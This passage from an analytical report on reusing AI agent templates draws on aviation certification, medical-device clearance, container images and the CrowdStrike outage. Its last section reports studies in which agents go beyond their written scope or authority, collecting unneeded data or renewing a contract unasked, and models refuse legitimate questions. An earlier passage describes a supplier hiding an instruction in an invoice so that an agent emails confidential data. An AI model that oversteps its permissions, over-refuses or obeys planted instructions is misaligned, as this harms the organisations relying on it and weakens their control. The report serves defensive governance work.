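4. Another company may then reuse the component without a further FAA review of its data. The component must be unchanged, the company must stay within the limits in the letter, and nobody may have found a new concern about safety, installation, operation, function or performance.
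5. The company confirms that the developer's assumptions hold in its own system. If one fails, the company loses the credit that depended on it. For example, the developer may have assumed that everyone would use the same compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions.
6. If anyone changes the component, the letter no longer covers it. The companies must analyse what the change affects and have the new version accepted as part of a project.

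Acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next. The second company still has to test the component's timing, memory use and interaction with other software on its own aircraft, which the developer usually can't do in advance. FAA staff read the original letter, contact the office that issued it, and look at any safety problems the component has had in service. The exemption from further review therefore covers only the component's own data.

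Partial credit may be the most useful idea here for a template library. A label such as "approved" doesn't tell a department which checks it can skip, but a list of credits would. For the invoice template, the reviewers might write something like this:

| What the FAA asks for | Possible entry for the invoice template |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Only bank staff use the agent, and it runs on the named model version |
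| Limits | One country per deployment and at most 5,000 invoices per search, the largest number tested |
| Adjustable settings | Three tested countries; any other country needs new tests |
| Full credit | The template has no tool that can change a record |
| Partial credit | It resisted hostile instructions in sample invoices; each department must repeat the test with its own invoice formats |
| No credit | The department must check that its credentials are read-only |
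| Known problems | The agent sometimes counts a refund from a supplier as an unpaid invoice |

A department could read this in a few minutes and see what work remained. Writing it would take much longer, because the reviewers would have to decide what each test result depended on.

The FAA still listed the circular as active in January 2026. The FAA's newer *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval* (2013) covers a related case, in which several aircraft functions share a set of computers and software. It lets the FAA accept such a system piece by piece, so a company can add an application without having the existing ones accepted again. The guidance describes this kind of acceptance as "very similar, but not identical" to the one in the 2004 circular. Many agents also share a platform, so an organisation could approve the platform's fixed limits once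 and count that approval towards each agent's own, while testing separately how the agents interact.

### Ariane 5

Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the official inquiry report (Lions, Lübeck et al., 1996), traced the accident to software that engineers had kept from Ariane 4.

The software ran in a guidance unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and was useless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could quickly restart the countdown after a late halt. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Lions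 and colleagues presumed the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A number that depended on this speed became too large for the software to convert into a 16-bit integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The guidance unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The rocket's main computer treated the unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

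The rocket had a backup guidance unit, but it had failed a fraction of a second before the main one. The designers had included the backup in case of random hardware faults, but it ran the same software as the main unit, so both failed for the same reason. An organisation that uses a second copy of an agent to check the first should expect the same weakness.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, to limit the computer's workload and because they believed these values would stay within safe bounds. That was true for Ariane 4's flight path. But the project partners agreed not to include Ariane 5's flight path in the guidance unit's requirements, and the source code did not explain why some variables were unprotected. As a result, outside reviewers had little chance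 of noticing the assumption.

The partners could also have caught the problem by feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight data into the unit on the ground. Instead, they used a software model of the unit in their full flight simulations, partly because they considered the real one already fully qualified. Lions and colleagues accepted the technical reasons for this but saw "a definite risk" in relying on the unit's separate qualification or its earlier use on Ariane 4.

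They recommended that the project state all restrictions on the use of equipment, identify the assumptions hidden in its software, and include the flight path in specifications and tests. Eight years later, the FAA asked for much the same in its circular. It also required companies to test how a reusable component handles unexpected or out-of-range data, and to deal with functions that a later user doesn't need.

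Stating the conditions would probably have helped here, because the engineers had already identified the variable and reasoned about its limits. With a written limit, someone could have checked the new flight path against it. Similarly, the AI security researcher's agent ignored her instruction once her inbox grew too large. If the template had stated the largest inbox tested, and she had read it, she would have had a reason to be careful.

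### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing changed the purpose of its software, whereas the engineers in the Ariane case kept old software and changed the rocket. The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false sensor readings activated MCAS.

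The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of aviation officials, examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing designed the MCAS software to improve the aircraft's handling in tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft did not behave acceptably close to a stall. Boeing's safety assessment covered a version with only high-speed values. The company considered high speed the critical case and didn't update the assessment when it added the low-speed values. The FAA certified the aircraft with a version two revisions later than the assessed one.

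Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker aircraft already used a version of it. People who reuse agent templates may be tempted to reason the same way and give a function less attention because it has worked elsewhere, even if the new version does more.

The FAA had approved the MAX by amending the certificate for the previous generation of 737s, which went back to an aircraft certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the parts it changes, and the parts those changes affect, meet the applicable requirements, but it does not have to reassess the rest.

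The assessment didn't cover the sensors that measured the angle at which the MAX's wings met the air, because Boeing had kept them unchanged from the previous model and adding MCAS didn't affect how they worked. But their readings now controlled MCAS, which could push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change".

A bank could make the same mistake with the invoice template. Suppose a department adds a tool for emailing suppliers. A reviewer may find that the new tool works correctly and that the part of the agent that reads invoices has not changed. But that part is now more dangerous, because a supplier can hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the agent email confidential data.

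The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed products. The reviewers found the process effective for separate changes but inadequate for cumulative effects, how systems fit together, and human factors. They recommended assessing every change as part of the whole aircraft, including its crew, with effort proportionate to the change's effect.

#### Assumptions about people

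Boeing also carried over the assumption that pilots who flew the MAX would have experience with the previous model. But some airlines, including Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX. These pilots were like users outside an agent template's approved scope.

Another assumption was that pilots would recognise a fault within one second and respond correctly three seconds later. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it only about one degree in those four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on these reaction times. In several FAA studies, pilots of small private aircraft took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions.

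Organisations make a similar assumption when they rely on a person to stop an agent's mistakes. If the bank approves an agent because a clerk will check every refund, it needs to test whether clerks catch bad refunds during normal work. Occasionally inserting a harmless wrong proposal, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, would test this.

#### Who knew about the change

FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing spread the description of MCAS across several documents and didn't update some of them when it extended the system to low speeds. The FAA also left much of the approval work to a Boeing unit that acted on the FAA's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The review team found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the work, though it did not object to delegation itself,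 which most aviation authorities use.

A template library also depends on delegation if departments check for themselves whether they are within the approved scope. The central team then learns of a change only if the department recognises it as important and reports it, and a department that wants to launch quickly has a reason not to report it.

#### The repair and the safety record

The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States in March 2019 and issued its summary for the aircraft's return to service in November 2020. According to the FAA (2020), this time it kept for itself every approval related to changes to MCAS. More than 40 staff worked full-time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours in total.

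Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle, and to leave the pilots enough control to counter it. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed MCAS as part of the whole system, they found another, extremely unlikely failure that required the pilots to respond quickly. Boeing added a monitor that detects the failure and shuts off the faulty commands.

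Despite the two crashes, aviation's safety record is very good. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. Those figures reflect pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation, not only type certification. But they show that approving a design once is compatible with a very high level of safety when regulators and airlines keep checking the aircraft afterwards.

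### Medical devices cleared by similarity

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most medical devices onto the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a legally marketed device with a similar intended use. More than 3,000 devices a year enter the market this way, according to an *Expert* article for regulatory specialists (Schmitt, 2023). A cleared device can then serve as the predicate for another.

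This differs from type certification because the new device only has to resemble an earlier one closely enough, not be a copy of it. Small differences can add up from one device to the next. Device B may be much like device A, and C much like B, while C differs considerably from A.

The evidence at the start of a chain can also be thin. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of meshes that surgeons use to support damaged tissue. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, and the FDA's website had no information about their safety or effectiveness. Six lacked the summary that the law requires, and the summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details. None had public clinical data. The FDA may hold unpublished evidence, but a doctor or a later manufacturer could not have checked it.

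#### Recalls along the chain

The best-known evidence on faults in these chains comes from Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*. They identified 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. This is the FDA's most serious category, for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. They then looked in both directions along the chain:

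- **Predicates:** they could identify the predicates of 127 devices. For 56 of these (44%), at least one predicate had also had a Class I recall.
- **Descendants:** 104 of the recalled devices had served as predicates for 265 later devices. Of the 104, 50 (48%) had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

Kadakia and colleagues also compared devices that had recalled predicates with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

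The comparison is more informative than the two percentages, which start from devices that had already been recalled. But it doesn't prove that faults passed from one device to the next. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, and some manufacturers may be less careful with everything they make. Matching can reduce the effect of these differences but may not remove it.

Eric Henry, who advises companies on device regulation at the law firm King & Spalding, made a different objection in his interview with Schmitt. A manufacturer may have corrected the fault that led to a recall, or the recall may have resulted from a change that the new device doesn't share. It's also possible that the predicate isn't recalled until after the new device is on the market. Even so, he advised manufacturers to monitor the devices their own applications rely on.

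A larger study published the same day, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics*, examined 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018 and counted less serious recalls as well. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, so a long record of use may be a good sign. The larger study also reached a more cautious conclusion about policy, that regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules on predicates.

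Serious recalls are uncommon. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimated that 0.9% of cleared devices have a Class I recall within nine years. Even if that rate were 6.4 times as high, it would be only about 6%. The estimate was 5.8% for devices that went through premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to prove that each device is safe and effective. Because the FDA generally reserves this individual review for the riskiest devices, raw recall rates don't show which method is safer.

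#### Copies of copies

The clearance chain is probably the closest match for how templates spread. Google Cloud, IBM and Oracle let users create a new template from an existing one or from part of one. Suppose one department copies the invoice template and adds suppliers' bank details. Another copies that version and lets suppliers ask the agent questions. Each reviewer sees one modest change to an approved template, but suppliers may now be able to get each other's bank details.

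To prevent this, reviewers could compare each new version with the original tested template as well as with the version it was copied from, so that they see both changes together. The library would need to record where every copy came from. The FDA's database does this only partly, and Kadakia and colleagues could not identify the predicates of 29 devices.

A library also needs a firm rule about withdrawn templates. Harlan Krumholz, a co-author of the study, told the Yale Daily News (2023) that a device the FDA has removed from the market can't serve as a predicate, but one its manufacturer has withdrawn still can. A bank that quietly withdraws a faulty template could have the same problem, because departments may keep copying versions they made earlier.

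### Applying aviation's method to agents

An organisation could adopt much of the FAA's method for reusable software. It could approve a template only after testing it in a real deployment, publish the assumptions behind each result, and stop accepting any result whose assumptions no longer hold. These steps don't depend on how the software works inside. Other parts of the method are harder to transfer.

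#### Inputs without limits

An engineer can set a limit for horizontal speed and test the software with values just below and above it. An agent that reads emails and invoices has no such boundary, because a hostile message can take countless forms. Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that even moving an attack from one place to another can change whether it works on an agent. A condition such as "Do not use with misleading documents" would be sensible, but no department could check it. A template's conditions will therefore be more reliable if they cover things that software can measure, such as the number of records, the permitted tools and the size of a payment.

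Agents are also less predictable than the software in these cases. When investigators fed Ariane 5's flight data into a simulation of the guidance unit, they reproduced the failure. An agent may act differently when given the same task twice, so one successful test is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary aircraft software. Reviewers have to repeat the test and state how often the agent failed.

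#### A supplier that changes the model

The FAA's acceptance letter names the exact version of a component, and companies that share credit must all use that version. A bank can also name a model version in its approval, but the supplier may retire that version, as in reuse (c).

The FAA's procedure for changes is also difficult to apply to a model. When engineers edit a component, they trace which requirements, code and tests the edit affects, and may need to repeat only some of the tests. Nobody can yet reliably trace which behaviours change when one large model replaces another, so the bank would have to repeat every test that involves the model. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the supplier can't replace it, but it would have to maintain that model and might miss improvements.

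Regulators can also justify more work on each change to an aircraft. The FAA spent 60,000 hours on the MAX, 150 times the 400 hours that the bank in the earlier example had for all of its invoice agents. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, so many flights benefit from one long review, whereas a template may need retesting within months.

#### Reports of failures

No review before deployment will find every problem. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reported on research that found no major consistent link between serious recalls of high-risk medical devices and the clinical evidence available before approval. The researchers called for more monitoring once devices are in use.

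Under the FAA's circular, the developer of a reusable component keeps a list of every company that uses it. Those companies report in-service problems to the developer and the FAA. A company that wants to reuse the component must first review the component's safety record. If the FAA orders a correction to any aircraft system that contains the component, the component may lose its reusable status.

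Companies that use AI agents have nothing as thorough. Outside security researchers found the faults in ServiceNow's and Amazon's products, and no public source gives a full count of failures for either. A department considering a supplier's template may therefore be unable to learn how it has performed elsewhere.

A bank can do better with its own library. It could list every deployment, including edited copies, and name someone responsible for reporting each agent's failures. The head of the second department could then read what had gone wrong in the first before installing the invoice agent.

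## Do repairs spread as fast as faults? Container images

A bank with a list of every deployment knows where its agents are, but it still has to get each correction to them. The best measurements of how well corrections spread come from container images, which developers have shared and built on for more than ten years.

### Images, layers and labels

A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, including parts of an operating system. A computer can start any number of identical running copies, called containers, from one image. An image is therefore like an agent template, and a container is like a deployment of that template.

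In *The Docker Hub Image Inheritance Network*, Opdebeeck, Lesy and colleagues explain how developers make images. A developer writes a short build file whose first line usually names an existing image, called the base image. Each later instruction adds a layer that records its changes. The finished image contains all the layers of its base plus its own. Developers publish images in a registry, an online store where others can download them. Docker Hub, the largest public registry, has official images, which must meet quality standards and receive regular maintenance, and community images, which anyone can publish.

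People can refer to a container image by tag or by digest. A tag is a label that the publisher can move to a different image. For example, the Python tag "3.11" might point to version 3.11.4 today and 3.11.5 next month. A digest is a code calculated from the image's content, so it always refers to exactly the same image.

### How a fault passes down

Suppose a base image contains a faulty component.

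1. A developer builds a new image on the base. The new image includes the base's layers, so it includes the fault.
2. Other developers build on that image, and theirs include the fault too.
3. The base's maintainers learn of the fault. They can't edit the existing image, so they publish a corrected one and move the tag to it.
4. The descendants still contain the old layers. Someone has to rebuild each of them on a corrected base, one level at a time.
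5. Containers that are already running keep the fault until someone replaces them with new ones.

*Death Is Not the End*, by Tekin, Suciu and colleagues, traced one such fault, which let outsiders disable a program remotely. It began in an image of Debian, a version of Linux. An image for running Java programs used the Debian image as its base, the image for the database OrientDB used the Java image, and a variant of the OrientDB image used the main one.

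The fault became public on 20 July 2022. On 2 August, the maintainers of the Java image stopped updating the tag that OrientDB relied on. Debian published a correction on 23 August, but the abandoned Java image kept it from reaching the OrientDB images. OrientDB's maintainers switched to a different Java image on 15 September, and both OrientDB images received the correction that day. The variant's build file named only OrientDB, so it would not have shown that an image further up had stopped receiving updates.

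### How many images have known faults

Shu, Gu and Enck scanned 356,218 images for *A Study of Security Vulnerabilities on Docker Hub* (2017), an early large study. The images had an average of more than 180 known vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker might exploit) each. Parent images commonly passed vulnerabilities to their children, and many images had gone hundreds of days without an update.

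The problem persists. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, scanned the 52,895 images whose faults could reach the most downloads, including downloads of images built on them. Of these, 96.3% had at least one known vulnerability and 93.4% had a critical one. One flaw in the compression library zlib was directly present in about 23,000 of the scanned images, and more than 1.1 million other images had inherited it.

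The median image had 885 findings, but that number isn't comparable with the 2017 average because Kapelinski and colleagues used three vulnerability scanners and counted a vulnerability once for each scanner that found it. The scanners also disagreed widely, with only 2.7% of the distinct vulnerabilities reported by all three and 66.8% reported by just one. A scanner detects components with known weaknesses but doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit them in practice.

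Heavily downloaded images had about as many vulnerabilities as the rest, with a correlation of −0.01, so a bank shouldn't assume its most popular template is its safest.

### How long repairs take

Tekin and colleagues followed 756,313 official images of 137 applications from January 2018 to July 2024. About half of the vulnerabilities they tracked came from a base image. Docker automatically rebuilds official images when an official base changes, which is an unusual advantage. The table compares these rebuilds with cases where maintainers edited the build file to name a newer base.

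| | Automatic rebuild | Change of base by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 640,527 | 20,461 |
| Median delay after the new base appeared | 1 day | 74 days |
| Mean delay | 3.7 days | 242 days |
| Share of inherited vulnerabilities fixed this way | 63.8% | 4.5% |

Maintainers fixed another 3.3% by replacing the faulty component in their own image without changing the base image. The remaining 28.4% were unfixed at the end of the study.

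Automatic rebuilds usually follow a new base image within a day, yet only 22% of inherited vulnerabilities were gone 30 days after they became public. Most of the delay must therefore come earlier, while everyone waits for the base image to include a fix. Even when someone had published a working example of an attack, maintainers fixed only 5.4% of cases within 30 days.

Some fixes never arrive because the base's maintainers have stopped updating it. This left 11% of inherited vulnerabilities unfixed, and the share rose from 10% for faults in the immediate base to 23% for faults at least three levels up. After updates to a base stopped, its vulnerabilities stayed in the images built on it for another 303 days on average.

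Tekin and colleagues also read 54 online discussions about late corrections. In 27, maintainers said they were waiting for the base to change, although they could have applied an available fix themselves. In nine, it was unclear who was responsible for the fix. Departments that share an agent template could easily end up in the same position, each assuming that the central team will fix a fault.

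Images outside the official programme often lack automatic rebuilds. Opdebeeck and colleagues examined 636,625 images from official and popular community repositories. Around half of those with a parent image used an outdated version of it on the day they were built. By the time of the study, up to 70% had an outdated parent, with a median lag of more than five months.

A company's internal files may get even less attention. *Closing the Gap* (2026) examined build files inside one large company and found that the median file had gone 838 days without a revision. This suggests that people seldom return to a file that works, though the images may be newer than the files, because rebuilding from an unchanged file that names a movable tag can still produce an up-to-date image. In 81.7% of the files, the program ran with full administrator rights inside its container, a risky setting that a newer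 base would not necessarily change.

### The XZ backdoor

A software version that never changes can preserve a fault long after the fault becomes public. In March 2024, the public learned that a developer using the name Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. The backdoor targeted the software that handles remote logins. Several major Linux distributions, including Debian, had already distributed the backdoor.

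More than a year later, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor. Counting the images other people had built on them, Binarly, a security company, found more than 35 infected images. In four cases, the infected tag was the newest one available for that image. There were probably more, because Binarly checked only a hand-picked list of repositories and only images built directly on the Debian ones.

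Binarly asked Debian to remove its backdoored images, but Debian left them online. Binarly agreed that people should use up-to-date images, but argued that keeping a known backdoor publicly available was still a significant risk. The practical danger is limited, because an attacker would need the backdoor's secret key, network access to the container and a remote login service running in it.

Every affected Debian image that was still tagged had a date in its tag, such as "unstable-20240311". Anyone who chose such a tag for stability also kept the backdoor. Someone who followed Debian's undated tags would have received a clean image at a later rebuild.

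### Faults that a rebuild cannot remove

Developers sometimes leave passwords or access keys in an image. Deleting a key in a later layer only hides it, because anyone who downloads the image can recover it from the earlier layer. Publishing a new image without the key doesn't help if the key still works.

Estimates of how often container images contain secrets depend heavily on what researchers count. One scanner flagged possible secrets in 76.9% of the images Kapelinski and colleagues studied, but only three of the 1,100 detections they checked by hand looked like real credentials. In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns and Decker (2023) found secrets in 8.5% of images from Docker Hub and private registries. They also found 275,269 internet hosts that relied on leaked private keys.

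In *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, Pagani and Ivanov (2026) tested whether leaked keys still worked. They found 98,816 possible secrets and confirmed 199 valid credentials, 81 of them for AI services. One messaging software supplier had shipped a default private key that customers were meant to replace, and 17,500 internet hosts still used it. ServiceNow's shared key for outside agents was the same kind of fault.

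People often remove a leaked key without cancelling it, which is a separate step. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, reported that about a quarter of developers removed an exposed key from the image within two days, but most of those keys still worked. Morag's employer, Flare, sells a service that detects such leaks. If an agent template contains a key, the bank has to cancel the key as well as correct the template.

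Unsafe settings can also survive a rebuild. Many organisations use Kubernetes to manage containers across many computers, and install applications on it with ready-made settings called Helm charts. Katchinskiy and Weizman (2025) warned in *The Risk of Default Configuration* that many of these charts favour convenience over security. The official chart for the Apache Pinot database exposed its main components to the internet without requiring a sign-in, and attackers used this to reach customers' data.

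The two Microsoft researchers then installed other popular applications whose settings suggested a similar problem. Most had at least some password protection, but a small group had none or used a preset username and password. The researchers didn't publish exact numbers. Microsoft (2026) described the same fault in the official chart for Mage AI, a tool for data and AI work. The fault let anyone on the internet run commands with almost complete control of the system, and attackers exploited it. As with the default roles in Amazon's agent toolkit, a customer could install the newest version of everything and still be exposed.

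### Maintained and minimal images

Good maintenance seems to help. Tekin and colleagues compared 16 popular unofficial images with official images of the same applications for a month. The median official image had 107 known vulnerabilities and the median unofficial one had 703. Official images also received updates about twice as often. Kapelinski and colleagues found that images updated within the past year had a median of 414 vulnerabilities, compared with 1,085 for older ones. Neither comparison proves that maintenance caused the whole difference, since the images may also contain different components.

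Another approach is to remove everything a program doesn't need. Docker, the company behind Docker Hub, offers "hardened" images of this kind and made many of them free. heise online's *Docker Inc. makes hardened images available for free* compared three images of the web server nginx:

| Image | Size | Known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Official, based on Debian | 67 MB | 3 high, 3 medium, 61 low |
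| Official, based on Alpine, a small version of Linux | 21 MB | 1 medium |
| Hardened, based on Alpine | 4 MB | None |

The hardened image's clean result comes from Docker's own listing. Most of the improvement in this example comes from choosing Alpine over Debian, which people could already do with the official images. Docker claims a reduction of more than 95% compared with traditional base images, according to Cloud Native Now's *Docker, Inc. Adds More Than a Thousand Free Hardened Container Images*. That claim fits the comparison with Debian but is much less informative for a customer who already uses a small image.

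Minimal images have drawbacks. The hardened nginx image lacks the tools that engineers use to debug a running container, and some applications need components that a minimal image leaves out. *Why Not Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Helm Charts?* (2023) cites research by Haque and Babar, who found that minimal images sometimes had more critical vulnerabilities than full-size versions.

The equivalent for agents is a template with only the tools and permissions its task needs. Removing an unused payment tool from the invoice template also removes all of that tool's faults, including those nobody has found. But it leaves departments less to build on, so some may add their own tools.

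### What a signature proves

Publishers can add a digital signature to an image, which proves that the holder of a particular secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. This protects people from forged or altered images, but it doesn't show that the original was safe. The backdoored Debian images came from Debian itself, so a Debian signature on them would have been valid.

A publisher can also sign statements about an image, such as a list of its components. According to Docker's *Why We Chose the Harder Path*, each of Docker's more than 2,000 hardened images comes with 17 signed statements. The signatures make a review easier because an auditor can check who made each statement. But the auditor still has to decide whether the statement is true and relevant to the planned use.

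Signatures also depend on the publisher keeping its key secret and choosing trustworthy components. Docker says the security firm SRLabs found no critical or high-severity problems in its hardened images, but found a medium risk related to key protection and trust in outside suppliers.

If the bank signs the invoice template, a department can confirm that it has the version the reviewers approved. But the signature proves only where the template came from, so it stays valid when another team deploys the same version for customers who dispute card payments, even if the template does not suit that job.

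### Copied and linked templates

A department can receive an agent template as a copy or through a link. A copied template works like a container image fixed by its digest, so the department keeps the version it installed, including its faults, until someone changes it. A linked template works like a movable tag, so the deployment follows the library's current version and receives both corrections and new faults.

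Microsoft's Agent Library and Google Cloud both, in effect, supply copies. ServiceNow's hosted service works more like a link, so the company could remove its dangerous example agent itself.

Copying an agent template is also less safe than copying a container image. An image contains the whole program, but a copied template usually relies on a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so copying doesn't prevent the drift in reuse (c).

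With a link, a correction changes the running agent's configuration, so the agent may no longer be the one its approvers tested. The bank could apply some changes automatically, such as removing an unused permission, and require new tests when a correction rewrites the instructions. Gringras's experiment showed that even well-meant safety wording can make a model less accurate.

Departments will also want to keep their own settings when the library sends a correction. As with container layers, the bank could keep the shared instructions and tools in a base that the library updates, and each department's country and language in a separate part. The combination would still need testing. About 4% of the base image changes that maintainers made by hand were later reversed, some because the application didn't work properly with the new base.

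Links can also stop working. Docker announced in August 2026 that the registry of Minimus, another supplier of hardened images, would go offline on 22 October. The problem can be harder to notice if a template's author changes jobs and nobody takes over, because its deployments would still look linked but receive no corrections. A library should therefore show who maintains each template and warn every department when maintenance ends.

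### The CrowdStrike update

An update on 19 July 2024 showed how much damage a link can do. CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new threats. That day, the company sent Windows computers a faulty file that crashed them by causing a memory error. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March when it released the file. More than eight million devices crashed, although the file was available for only 78 minutes.

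The correction spread much more slowly. Some computers kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, so a security bulletin by the IT company Calian (2024) gave customers instructions for manual repairs. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows computers running the software to be back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

A bad update to an agent template could be hard to undo for another reason. A bank can restore the previous version within minutes, but it may not be able to recover payments the agent has already made.

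The usual safeguard is a staged release, in which a supplier sends an update to a small group, checks the results and then sends it to everyone else. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company added deployment stages and acceptance checks and improved its automated tests after the failure.

### One correction, 40 deployments

Staging also delays good corrections. Suppose the bank discovers that its invoice template lets the agent start other agents, which it has no reason to do. The template has 40 deployments, of which 25 are linked and 15 are copies. The bank corrects the template and updates five linked deployments the same day, then the other 20 linked deployments two days later.

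In general, if N deployments are linked, k of them get the update first and the bank waits w days, staging adds

(N − k)w

deployment-days of exposure to the old fault. Here that is 20 × 2 = 40. In return, a faulty correction reaches only k deployments before the bank can stop it.

The copies depend on their owners for repairs. If the owners take as long as the maintainers who changed a base image by hand, the average delay will be 242 days. The actual delay may be longer, since that figure counts only changes that maintainers eventually made.

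| | Linked, all at once | Linked, in stages | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Exposure to the old fault if the correction works | None | 40 deployment-days | 3,630 deployment-days |
| Deployments affected if the correction is faulty | 25 | 5 | None, until owners adopt it |

The copies account for about 99% of the remaining exposure, so the bank would gain very little by skipping the two-day wait and far more by contacting the copies' owners. If all the owners made the correction after a week, the copies' exposure would fall from 3,630 deployment-days to 105.

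Two days is long enough to notice a crash like CrowdStrike's, but an agent's faults can be less obvious. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' study usually finished the assigned task even when they did something unsafe, so users might see no reason to complain. The bank should repeat its safety tests on the five updated agents before it continues. It should also choose five that differ in data and settings, because a fault that affects only one country's invoices won't appear if all five handle invoices from another country.

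The bank has to know who owns the 15 copies before it can contact them. Binarly ran into this problem with the XZ backdoor. Its researchers had to search repository by repository because Docker Hub offers no way to look up which images build on a given base. A template library can avoid that work by recording each copy when someone makes it.

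## Can software keep an agent within its approved scope?

A record of every copy lets the bank see where its template went, but it doesn't stop a team from using a copy for a job it wasn't approved for. If software could prevent that, people holding the three views on template libraries would largely agree. Supporters could let staff deploy templates freely, critics would have less to fear from a copied agent, and approving each deployment could mostly be an automatic check of its settings. People would still disagree about faults within the approved scope, such as wrong answers about invoices.

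OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example of why this is difficult. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so the work can continue. The agent may have permission to pay that supplier, and the amount may be within its limit. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

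An organisation can state a limit in four ways. The table applies them to the invoice template.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Answer only staff questions about supplier invoices" | Requests the model recognises as outside its job | Disguised requests, and extra steps that seem helpful |
| Permissions | A read-only credential for one country's invoices | Any action or data the credential doesn't cover | A permitted action for the wrong purpose |
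| Registry of allowed tools | One reviewed version of the invoice search tool | Unreviewed tools and versions | Misuse of an approved tool |
| Check before each action | A rule or second model that compares the action with the task | Permitted actions that don't fit the task | Cases the rule omits or the model misjudges |

### Instructions

Instructions are easy to write, but they work only if the model recognises that a request is outside its job and declines it. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested each of 20 open-weight models in 21 roles, such as a medical scheduler, with detailed instructions on what to answer and what to refuse. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of plainly unrelated exam questions. Rewording the questions to sound like part of the job raised the figure to 71%.

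Strict models can also refuse legitimate questions. One Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised questions in English, but also 27% of the legitimate ones. Prompts that directed models back to their instructions helped, by as much as 41% for Llama 3.3. The test measured answers, not actions, and these models are now more than a year old.

Newer models with tools also break written limits, especially when a limit keeps them from reaching their goal. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by going outside the written scope. Depending on the model, agents stayed within scope in 34% to 87% of runs. Whether the wording was formal or casual made no significant difference. A more capable model can also be better at staying within scope. Claude Opus 4.8 did so at a rate 36 percentage points higher than the less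 capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An agent doing ordinary office work usually has a permitted way to finish the task. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a user asks for a follow-up email to a customer. The contact record contains enough information, but the agent can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

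Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. Those that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped their authority in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting more data than they needed. This was rarely necessary, since at least one run finished without overstepping in 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed. When one of the three worst models overstepped on a task at least once, it did so in about five of every six runs on average. Reviewers have a good chance of finding such a consistent fault before they approve a template.

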